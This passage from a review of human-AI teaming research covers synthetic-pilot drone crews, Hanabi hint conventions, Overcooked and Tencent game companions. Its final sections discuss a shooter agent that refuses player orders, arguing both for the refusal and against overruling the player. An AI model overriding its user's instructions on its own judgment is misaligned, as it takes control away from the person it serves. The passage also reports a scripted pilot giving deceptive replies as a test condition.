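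The expert's crews also show that asking questions is not always a sign of poor coordination. They sent the most updates and asked the most questions, partly because the expert's script called for timely ones. A pilot who asks for the next target before the crew needs it is also anticipating a problem.

### Does the label "AI" matter?

People may also treat a teammate differently because they think it is a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 20 crews, all with human pilots. They told the navigators and photographers in half the crews that the pilot was synthetic.

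Crews that thought the pilot was synthetic gave 696 suggestions in total, compared with 511 in the others. Cooke and colleagues took this as a sign that people want more control over a machine, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45). Both groups performed about equally well. People who thought the pilot was synthetic liked it more and were more eager to work with it again, perhaps because the pilot was actually human and so seemed very capable for a machine.

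The deception may not have worked well. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" group said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question itself may have suggested this to them. The 2019 review describes coordination as rigid in this experiment too, but Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference in how regular the two groups' messages were. The label alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why crews with the real synthetic pilot were less efficient.

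### When the AI starts to fail

In later experiments, a researcher secretly played the AI pilot from a script, so every crew could face the same failures at planned moments. This would be difficult to arrange with a real system.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues studied 30 crews in this way in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*. The first mission had no failures. In the next four, displays went blank, the "AI" responded wrongly to messages, or a simulated hijacker flew the drone to an enemy location while the pilot gave deceptive replies. The human members filled in a trust questionnaire after the first and last missions.

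Trust in the AI fell. According to the abstract, people also pushed less information to it, but in the detailed results navigators pushed significantly more to the AI during the missions with failures, and the change for photographers was not significant (*p* = 0.060). The two humans also pushed more information to each other. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that trust between the humans tended to rise, but they also report that navigators trusted photographers significantly less after the failures.

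Bhatti and colleagues suggest that pushing could serve as a measure of trust. With an AI teammate, this measure would have been misleading, since people sent more to a pilot they trusted less, perhaps to keep it under control. Practice may also explain some of the increase, because the mission without failures always came first. Status updates also became more frequent over the missions in the earlier experiment with human pilots.

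In another experiment from the same programme, 22 crews flew ten missions with a scripted pilot. Some failures affected only a display. In others, the pilot kept asking a question that a teammate had already answered, left a target before the photographer was ready, or adjusted its altitude for the wrong target. Adjusting for the wrong target is a wrong-referent error, like attacking the dragon when the sender had pinged the opponent beside it. A teammate could correct this error by sending the right details again.

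The researchers sorted the crews into three groups by performance. The table shows how many messages per minute the best and worst groups sent:

| Crews and messages | No failure | Display failure | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best crews, pushing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Best crews, pulling | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Worst crews, pushing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Worst crews, pulling | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

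The best crews pushed and pulled more as failures became harder, although the researchers had expected good crews to push more and pull less. Their ratio of pushing to pulling fell from about 1.5 without a failure to 1.3 when the AI failed. The worst crews communicated about as much during an AI failure as during a display failure. When a teammate's behavior stops making sense, its partners can no longer anticipate it, so asking becomes more useful.

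This comparison is partly circular. The researchers grouped the crews partly by how many failures they had overcome, and a crew could overcome a failure only by sending or requesting particular information. The best crews would therefore tend to send more of these messages even if they did not communicate better in general.

### From scripted pilots to current models

None of these crews worked with a language model. A current model could understand a far wider range of messages than the synthetic pilot, so its partners would probably not need a template and might spend less effort on wording and more on what the pilot needs to know. But a model that speaks only when someone addresses it could still be as passive as the synthetic pilot, however well it understands messages.

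These experiments are also less useful to designers of voice-controlled teammates because the crews used text chat. When Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews using chat with ten using voice, the voice crews scored higher in every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did time their coordination differently. Listeners hear a spoken message at once, so asking is quicker, but the message may interrupt someone who would have read a text message later.

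For designers, the most useful comparison may be between the expert pilot and the other two. The expert followed a script for when to ask and what to pass on, and crews with the expert were more efficient, worked together better and handled surprises better. But the expert was also a trained person who could fly well and understand unexpected messages, so the script can't explain all of the difference. An experiment could isolate the script's effect by giving every crew the same AI pilot and changing only whether it waits for questions or follows the expert's script.

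## Experiments on hints between people and AI in Hanabi and similar games

In the card game Hanabi, researchers can measure how much a player understands beyond the words of a message, which they can't do in studies of crews, even though they can count the messages. Hanabi's rules limit messages so strictly that a computer can work out exactly what a player knows from literal content alone. Researchers can then check whether the player does better than that knowledge allows.

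### What a hint leaves out

In Hanabi, a team builds five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team scores a point for every card it adds to a pile, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players can see their partner's cards but not their own.

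On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives, and the third loss ends the game.
- Discard a card, which earns back one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Spend a token on a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand.

Hints are the only messages about a player's own cards. Like a plain ping, a hint marks something without specifying what to do about it. Suppose the red pile has only its 1, no other red card is visible, and a player points to one of the partner's cards and says "red". If the partner considers only the literal content, the card has a 7/9 chance of failing, because nine red cards remain unseen and only the two 2s would fit. But hint tokens are scarce, and a partner who wonders why the player used one on this card now may well conclude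 that the hint means "play it".

Bard, Foerster and Chandar (2019) proposed Hanabi as a challenge for AI research and argue that it makes reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions central. But Hanabi covers only part of the problem of inferring intent from sparse signals. Both players already know the goal and the limits, so the player who receives a hint mainly has to infer the next action, and doesn't have to do so during combat.

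### Private codes

An agent that learns by self-play practises with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises the score, including arbitrary codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" can mean "play the first card from the left". This works between copies that trained together, but a new partner would learn only which cards are blue.

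Hanabi agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post that introduced software for Hanabi research, describes ten trained agents that scored over 23 points with their usual partners but averaged 2 or 3 in new teams. That is less than the 5.1 points scored by a simple hand-written strategy that gives hints at random.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found one agent that hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card. Another agent, trained separately, took the same hint as an order to play the second card. The paper illustrates the problem with a simpler game, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, copies of an agent practise together, so they learn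 to agree on one of the nine. Strangers can't tell the nine apart, so if both choose among them at random they average 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out.

Other-Play is a training method that makes agents look for such choices. During practice, it randomly relabels whatever the rules treat as interchangeable, separately for each player. Formally, it looks for the strategy π that maximises

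average over all relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. An agent that tries to use "blue" as a code will find that its partner often sees a different colour, so the code stops paying off.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them with one another. The extra task in the table is to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown.

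| Training method | Average score with its training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with the training partner hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the problem. The extra task alone also helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards.

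Other-Play relabels colours during training, but this can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play the fifth card". *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a more natural convention among such agents, in which a hint about a card's rank means "play this card" and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour.

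Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents of the same design, so its good score with unfamiliar AI partners did not carry over to people.

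*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a stricter method, in which an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed player had taken them. At level 1, that player acts at random, so a hint conveys almost nothing beyond its literal content, as with the literal listener in the Rational Speech Acts model. At level 2, the agent interprets actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, and so on. Separate training runs with the same starting player provably lead to the same strategy, so agents don't have to guess the conventions of a partner trained separately by this method. Level 1 agents reached 20.92 points without relying on conventions.

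### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues turned the literal reading into a measuring tool. In *The Convention Gap*, published in September 2026, they calculate how often a player's cards should fail if the player knows only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then subtract how often those cards did fail:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − observed failure rate

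In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. One copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 is visible in the partner's hand or the discard pile. This leaves the following:

| Possible card | Unseen copies | Fits on a pile? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
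| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 80 plays like this one and only 10 failed, the observed rate would be 12.5% and the gap would be +50 percentage points. In this example the player has no information about the other cards in the hand. When hints constrain those cards, the calculation includes them too.

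Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. Every arrangement of hidden cards that fits the record is then equally likely, so the literal probability is the true one. To check this, they simulated about 2.06 million plays that met all three conditions and found a gap of −0.01 points.

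A nonzero gap in fair games therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, as long as the player had no other source. It doesn't show how much information they carried, or that the player reasoned about intent. In one simulation, a program that always played the newest card its partner had just pointed to reached a gap of +15.5 points because the partner tended to point to playable cards. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the partner conveyed nothing extra, since positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out.

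### People with people, and people with AI

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The games between people came from the website hanab.live. The games between people and AI came from an earlier experiment in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017). Fukushima's team simulated the third set, which consists of games among seven AI agents that follow hand-written rules.

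| Whose plays | Number of plays | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 points |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 points |
| AI with AI partners | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 points |

The figure for AI pairs mostly reflects their caution. In 81.7% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so the gap was zero regardless of what the partner's hints meant. Among plays with some literal risk, the gaps were +45.2 points for human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for AI pairs.

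People in human pairs took more literal risk than they had to, but their plays failed less often than the literally safest cards would have. The cards they played failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the cards with the lowest literal failure probability on the same turns.

The contrast between human and AI partners was sharpest for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, these cards were predicted to fail 68.5% of the time but failed only 22.3%. With AI partners, they were predicted to fail 72.2% of the time and failed 84.3%. If a partner tends to point to the playable cards, the cards left over will be worse than average, which could explain much of the excess failure with AI partners. Rule-based agents also did 13 points worse than predicted on these cards, even though they don't read a human convention into the absence of a hint, as people might.

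The comparison between human and AI partners is also weakened by the fact that the two sets of games come from different platforms and different groups of people. The players on hanab.live belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so their gap is probably larger than that of casual players. In the games with AI, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. Giving every participant equal weight lowers the gap in those games to +14.6 points, so those two people don't account for most of it.

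### How much the AI partner matters

Comparing the AI partners gives stronger evidence, because the 2017 experiment randomly assigned one of three agents as the partner for each game. Outer gives hints that tell its partner something new. Intentional chooses hints to get the person to do specific things with the cards. Full does the same and also treats every hint it receives as a signal to play or discard.

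| AI partner | Literal failure probability of people's plays | Observed failure rate | Convention gap | Failure rate when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 points | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 points | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 points | 30.8% |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Differences between people can't easily explain this, because all 22 participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full.

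Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, 39.0% compared with about 36% for Full and Intentional. But only 43.5% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional, so people who assumed that a hint meant "play this" were wrong more often with Outer. An AI teammate that chooses hints to be as informative as possible may still mislead people if it does so without accounting for how they will interpret them.

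Full had the opposite problem. People failed least with it as their partner, but 15.4% of its own plays failed because it would play any hinted card that might be playable. Of the three partners, Intentional gave people their highest average score. It almost never played a card unless it was certain the card was playable. It chose its own hints by considering how the person would likely read them, but was cautious about inferring intent from the hints it received.

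Fukushima and colleagues also paired a new version of Full with five language-model setups, including GPT-5.4, in games played by late April 2026. Full's plays had gaps of +11.8 to +37.8 points, so the models' hints helped it beyond their literal content. The models took few risks. About 96% of GPT-5.4's plays were cards that were certain to fit, so there is almost no evidence about whether it could read Full's hints. Most games stopped at a 30-round limit, and the researchers tried only one prompt design, so the results may not hold for other prompts or newer models.

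A person and an AI can also fail to build a convention together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compares pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs in a game where partners describe things to each other over several rounds. Human pairs quickly settled on short descriptions based on analogies, while AI pairs kept sending long geometric ones. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a convention that the AI did not adopt.

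### A hint about one card that means another

Agents can learn conventions among themselves. Fukushima and colleagues measured five levels of Off-Belief Learning agents, with each level playing against itself:

| Level | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Convention gap | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 points | 21.09 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 points | 23.45 |
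| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 points | 23.97 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 points | 24.05 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 points | 24.16 |

Agents at higher levels played cards that were riskier under a literal reading of the hints, but failed less often than the level 1 agent. Most of the improvement in score came at level 2, and levels above that added less than a point. The results come from one trained agent per level, so they don't show how much performance would vary between training runs.

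In a follow-up from October, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for the situations that produce the gap. Three quarters of the gap at level 5 came from one rule, playing a card as soon as the partner has named its colour. When agents did this, their plays should have failed 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8%, a gap of 40.3 points. People used the convention about as successfully, with a gap of 40.9 points.

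People did much better than the agents with a convention called the finesse, in which one player points to a card to signal that the partner should play a different one. In human pairs, players made 193 plays of a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. In a team game, this would be like pinging the tower to make a teammate attack the dragon, which works only if both players have learned the same convention.

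Level 5 agents rarely tried finesse plays and gained little when they did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that Off-Belief Learning may be unable to express this kind of hint, because it interprets each action as if a fixed player had taken it. Learning the finesse would make an agent easier for these people to play with, but Level 5 agents scored well without it, averaging 24.16 points compared with 18.52 in the human games.

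The researchers also blocked some of the agents' conventions. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the score fell by about 2 points, but the agents played many of the same cards a turn later. Blocking eight conventions together reduced the score by 1.84 points, although the losses from blocking each one separately added up to only 0.77. A team may therefore seem not to need a signal only because it has another way to convey the same information.

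The human results held up in a second set of 1,858 games from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), which Dizdarević and colleagues published in 2025. Those games come from the same website, so they confirm how that community plays but provide little evidence about people in general. The challenge also provides artificial partners trained to imitate human games, so that developers can test agents without recruiting people. But when Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitators, these reproduced the conventions that people share with the agents but not the distinctively human ones. An agent could therefore do well with such an imitator and still misinterpret a finesse from a real person.

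### Which partners people like

A good score doesn't guarantee that people will want to play with an agent again. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though the two kinds of agent had similar scores. An agent's hints can also affect whether people think it is human. Liang, Proft and colleagues collected 246 surveys for *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (2019). When the agent took account of what its hints implied, 41% of participants thought their partner was human, compared with 24% when the agent chose hints by a measure of information.

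Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed questionnaires for such impressions. In their Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students learned whether each partner was human only after playing with it. They then rated their agreement with statements, such as that the partner had made its goal clear, from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Cooperativity ratings averaged 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent.

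The rule-based agent's strategy drew on human play, which probably made it easier to follow. The learned agent had practised only with the rule-based agent and was likely to make more mistakes with anyone else, so the students may have rated it poorly as much for its mistakes as for being hard to read. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with objective results such as error rates.

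The final questionnaire left out a statement about whether the partner could tell that the two of them had different approaches to the goal, because it did not fit well with the other statements. Students were also unusually unsure how to answer it. People may therefore be able to say that a partner was cooperative without being able to judge whether it noticed a misunderstanding. Students rated their own contribution about the same with all three partners, at 4.5 to 4.7, even when they thought the partner was poor.

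### Overcooked, where actions are the only signal

Hanabi players can send hints, but in Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooking game, an AI partner usually has to infer what a person intends from their movements alone. The players share a kitchen and earn a common reward for completing dishes. If someone puts an onion on a counter between two halves of the kitchen, the partner has to work out whether to pick it up.

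Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents did badly with people in this game, as they do in Hanabi. Researchers have since trained agents with large groups of simulated partners, hoping that some will resemble real people. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that variety alone isn't enough, because no group of simulated partners can cover everything people do, and an agent that copes with everyone may still be poor at keeping up good teamwork.

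Their method has three stages. First, they train a varied pool of simulated teams and reward actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. Next, they train a model to estimate which of these teams the current play most resembles. Finally, they train the agent to steer play towards the patterns of the better teams. If *p*(*m*) is the estimated resemblance to team *m*, and *S*(*m*) is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, then the quality of the current play is

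*Q* = Σ *p*(*m*) × *S*(*m*)

The agent earns a bonus when *Q* rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool has two teams, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. If the probability that play resembles the better team is 30% at first, *Q* is 0.55. If that probability then rises to 60%, *Q* rises to 0.70 and the bonus is based on the increase of 0.15.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with the AI, and the other 20 played in pairs with the AI as a third teammate. Everyone played in three kitchens with the new agent and two comparison agents, and the players were not allowed to talk.

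The new agent did significantly better than both rivals in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In teams with one person, it averaged 251.4 points in a kitchen where ingredients had to pass along a chain, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 for the rivals. In teams with two people, it averaged 479.1 in a kitchen where players depended on one another for supplies, compared with 435.1 and 423.0. People still trusted their AI teammates less than their human ones. The game waited for every player to choose an action before moving on, so nobody had to interpret a teammate's movements under time pressure.

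Steering towards a high-scoring pattern is also different from understanding what a teammate wants. In this experiment, the pattern rarely conflicts with what the teammate wants because everyone shares the same reward. But if someone put the onion on the counter as part of a different plan, the AI might still steer the team towards its own plan, and the score would not show whether it had misread that person or overruled them.

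## AI teammates that take pings and spoken commands in commercial games

An AI teammate in a commercial team game has to act on a signal within seconds, because the game doesn't wait for every player to choose an action as the Overcooked experiment did. Tencent has described three systems that try to do this, one that takes pings in Honor of Kings and two that take spoken orders in shooters. They also differ in how the agent handles an order that looks like a mistake.

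### From a ping to a move in Honor of Kings

Tencent's earlier agents for Honor of Kings could easily beat very good human players, but they had no way to receive a message from a teammate. Gao and colleagues built agents that respond to the game's ordinary signals, which a player sends by dragging a button onto the small map. The system handles each signal in three steps:

1. Hand-written code turns the signal into a command that gives a place on the 144-cell map, an event (one of the 103 units in the game, such as a monster or a tower) and a 20-second limit.
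2. A neural network called the selector estimates how valuable each available command would be for each agent, including the commands that the agents generate themselves. Each agent takes the most valuable one.
3. Another network controls the agent's character until the next round of selection.

When an agent receives a human's command, it uses the location but ignores the event, and takes whatever action its control network rates highest there. Gao and colleagues considered it impossible to design a separate reward for every event, so a player who wants a teammate to watch the dragon may get one who walks over and attacks it.

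To teach the agents to go where a command sends them, the researchers added a reward for each step:

movement reward = distance to the place before the step − distance after it

An agent that moves from ten units away from its commanded goal to nine earns a reward of 1, and loses it if it moves back. The weight of this reward, relative to the rewards for playing well, determines how readily the agent obeys. With a high weight, agents completed nearly all of their commands but won far fewer matches, because the commanded move was not always the best one and could get them killed. Gao and colleagues chose a weight at which agents completed 82% of commands, about the same as people, and still won about half of their matches against the strongest earlier agents.

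The selector learned to value a command by the rewards an agent collects while carrying it out, with rewards after arrival counting double. For example, if an agent would earn 0.2 on the way to the dragon and 1 for killing it, the trip is worth 0.2 + 2 × 1 = 2.2. If the agent would arrive too late for the kill, the trip is worth only 0.2, and clearing a lane may be better. The rewards are for things like kills, gold and damage to towers, not for whether the player who sent the ping got what they wanted.

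The selector also trained on commands from another network, not on real pings. That network had learned from matches played by the top 1% of players. For each moment in those matches, the "command" was the place where the player was 20 seconds later. The agents therefore learned where strong players go, which may differ from where they ask others to go.

### The test with 30 players

Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 average players (from the top 30%) tried three kinds of agent without knowing which was which. One kind ignored pings, one picked a command at random, and one used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the kind that ignores pings. The table shows how often each team won:

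| Team | Agents that ignore pings | Agents that obey at random | Agents with the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Teams with more people won less because the agents play better than the people who replace them. Each player had 20 matches as the only human on the team. If these were split evenly among the three kinds of agent, each figure in the first two rows comes from about 100 matches. With samples of that size, the selector's 12-point advantage over ignoring pings could be chance if we look only at top players, but chance is unlikely to explain both rows together.

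The selector agents followed 73% of top players' commands, close to the 75% rate at which top players followed each other's. They followed 61% of average players' commands, while average players followed 72% of each other's. Average players may have sent worse commands, or the selector may undervalue plans that suit weaker players, since it was trained on commands from a model of the top 1% of players.

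Some of the extra wins may have come from people taking the agents' good advice, so the higher win rate doesn't prove that the agents understood their partners. Agents with the selector also sent commands of their own, and people followed more than 70% of them, while the agents that ignored pings sent none. To separate the two effects, researchers could test one agent that responds to pings but never sends commands, and another that sends commands but ignores pings.

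### What a win rate hides

Strong agents can win even if they ignore what their partner wants, so choosing agents by win rate can favor unresponsive ones. With one top player, agents that ignored pings had a win rate 14 percentage points higher than agents that obeyed them at random.

Counting responses doesn't solve the problem, because the agent chooses which event to pursue. If it kills a dragon that the player wanted guarded, the kill still counts as a response.

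Top players gave agents that ignored pings 2.2 out of 5 for how well they responded, agents that obeyed at random 2.5, and agents with the selector 4.1. Their overall ratings were 2.5, 1.2 and 4.5, respectively. They thought the random agents responded slightly better than those that ignored pings, but liked them much less. Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration matters, but not as much as winning. However, they had told players to win as often as possible and paid them $5 per match plus $2 for a win, which probably made winning seem more important than it would in ordinary play.

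*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 30 players chose up to five goals each for a match. More players chose a high personal score than victory. The other goals in the top five were taking part in fights, pulling off impressive plays and collecting resources. The researchers then trained agents to help with the four personal goals as well as with winning.

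The simplest method is to reward the agent whenever its partner does well. An agent trained in this way followed its partner around for the whole match, and its team won far less often. It could earn rewards for things that the partner would have achieved alone. The improved method subtracts those:

human gain = what the partner achieves with the agent's help − what the partner would be expected to achieve with the original agent

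If a partner would normally earn 3 points from a situation but earns 5 with help, the agent gets credit for 2. If the partner earns 3 either way, the agent gets none.

Another test with 15 top players and 15 average ones compared the new agents with the original ones, which had trained only to win:

| Result | Top players, original agents | Top players, new agents | Average players, original agents | Average players, new agents |
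|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Impressive plays per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in fights | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Overall rating, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players preferred the new agents, which won slightly less often than the original ones. The difference in wins in this test is small enough to be due to chance, but the new agents also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated matches. One player said that the original agents had often left them "feeling isolated and undervalued". In one scene, an original agent competed with its partner for a monster and took it, whereas a new agent left the monster for its partner, a difference that might not show up in the win rate.

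The ratings may exaggerate the improvement, because players were told that the agents would help them with their individual goals, which the original agents had never been trained to do. The new agents use their partner's recent play to decide how to help, but they pursue the same four goals for everyone rather than working out what a particular person wants. Someone who wanted to practise a difficult ability would get the same kind of help as someone trying for a high score. Gao and colleagues did not compare these agents with the ones that respond to pings, so it isn't clear which kind players would prefer.

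### Spoken orders in Arena Breakout

Many shooters let players direct AI teammates with hotkeys or a command wheel, but an order such as "attack" doesn't name a target. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion for Tencent's first-person shooter (FPS) Arena Breakout: Infinite that takes spoken orders such as "take cover behind that tree". F.A.C.U.L stands for "FPS AI Companion who Understands Language".

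Speech recognition first turns the order into text. A small language model then splits the text into separate commands, identifies the action and target in each, and estimates its confidence. If its confidence is high, the companion carries out the commands. If not, a larger model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, interprets the order again and writes a short program from ready-made functions such as "move to" and "open door".

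Training teaches the small model to give a high probability to the right action for commands it supports, and to spread its probability evenly over all the actions for commands it doesn't. Without the training on unsupported commands, a model may give a high probability to a wrong action because the right one isn't on its list.

The companion also has to find the object that the player means. It compares the player's description with labels and pictures of objects in the scene, then considers each object's distance and direction. In one illustration, a faraway object matches the words best, with a score of 0.9, but scores only 0.1 for distance. The companion chooses another that scores 0.8 on both. This should prevent the companion from choosing the wrong object in some cases, although a player may occasionally mean the distant one.

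Wei and colleagues tested the system on 2,550 commands from 100 game sessions. It responded correctly to 87.2% of them, so a player who gives 25 commands in a session can expect about three mistakes. The average delay was 613 milliseconds. Using the larger model for every command raised accuracy to 89.2%, but the system could handle less than a quarter as many commands per second.

The correct answers used for scoring came partly from players, who gave each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At least two experienced players reviewed the failures and decided what the companion should have done. These reviewers had to infer what the speaker meant. Stewart's objection to Shattuck's scoring also applies, because an acceptable alternative may count as wrong.

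When the small model is uncertain, the system uses a larger one, and Wei and colleagues do not describe the companion asking the player what they meant. Skipping the question saves time in a firefight. The larger model can resolve some unclear orders, such as "back to the last room", because its input includes the player's earlier commands. But if a player facing two doors says "throw a grenade in there", the larger model may have no better evidence about which room they mean. Horvitz's rule would sometimes favour asking in that case, if the player had time to answer.

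Asking the player whenever the small model is unsure would still miss most of the mistakes. Working alone, the small model misinterpreted about 640 of the 2,550 commands. In the combined system it passed only 402 commands to the larger model, so it must have been confidently wrong about at least 238 others. The combined system misinterpreted about 291 commands, so perfect answers from the player would have prevented at most about 53 of those errors. A better measure of confidence might help more than a larger model or questions to the player.

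In a separate study, 24 players compared the companion with random human teammates, a command wheel and playing alone, and chose the best of the four on six criteria. The companion and the human teammates were the favourites for enjoyment and help with winning. Players chose the companion most often for teamwork, accuracy in carrying out commands and casual play. The command wheel came last on most criteria.

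Wei and colleagues chose people who played often and had used the companion before. These players have probably learned which phrases work, and the sample is less likely to include people who tried the companion and gave up on it. The study shows that some regular users like the system, but not how well it would understand a newcomer. It also compared the companion with strangers, who may be less pleasant company than friends.

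### An agent that can refuse

An AI agent that Tencent presented at the gamescom dev conference in Cologne on August 24, 2026, can openly refuse a player's orders. This differs from an Honor of Kings agent passing over a ping or a companion misunderstanding an order. Jing-Wen Yang, who leads the team responsible for the agent, demonstrated it in the mobile shooter Peacekeeper Elite. According to Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*, the agent treats what a player says as one input among several.

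The agent has two layers. The slower layer is a model that handles both images and text, and it uses maps and a written situation report to decide what to do. A faster system, trained by trial and error in simulation, controls movement, aiming and shooting. When a player speaks, the agent separates tactical remarks from casual chat. Only the tactical remarks reach the slower model, along with the situation report, advice written by game designers, and a description of the agent's goals and personality.

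In Yang's first example, the agent is low on health and the nearby buildings are unsafe. The player calls for a retreat, so the agent breaks off, finds cover and heals. In the second, the agent is fighting an exposed enemy at close range. The player tells it to find a vehicle, but it refuses and keeps shooting.

There is a good case for that refusal. The player may not have seen the enemy, or may have started speaking before it appeared. A player who asks for a vehicle presumably wants the agent to survive long enough to bring it, so finishing the fight first may serve that goal better than obeying at once. The Honor of Kings tests also showed that near-total obedience loses matches, and even top players ignored a quarter of one another's commands.

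But the player may know something the agent doesn't, perhaps that three more opponents are approaching and the vehicle is the only way out. The player may also accept a higher risk of losing for a more exciting escape, just as players in the 2024 experiment preferred agents that won slightly less. An agent that refuses because it expects the order to reduce the chance of winning would be overruling the player's goal, not correcting a mistake. If it refuses without explanation, the player can't tell whether it misheard, misunderstood or disagreed, and so doesn't know whether to repeat the order, rephrase it or give up.

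Yang recognises part of this problem and lists, among other challenges, keeping the agent's words, intentions and actions consistent so that players can understand what it is doing and why. As a simple compromise, the agent could say "enemy close, vehicle after" and obey if the player repeats the order. The repetition would show that the player had heard the objection and still wanted the vehicle. Speaking takes time, but the agent can keep shooting while it talks.

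Whether refusing an order helps depends on whether the agent or the player is right more often when they disagree, and by how much. Inven Global reports no test with players, and two chosen examples aren't enough to tell. Tencent would need to record the orders the agent refuses, replay similar situations with an agent that obeys, and ask the players afterwards what they wanted.

### What players make of AI teammates

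The South Korean company Krafton let the public try an AI teammate, PUBG Ally, in the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds for about two weeks from June 17, 2026. Each player paired up with the AI and talked to it through a microphone. Two of the developers told NVIDIA in an interview that a language model with 2 billion parameters runs on the player's own computer, because larger models on remote servers often responded too slowly. A separate system handles aiming and other fast reactions.

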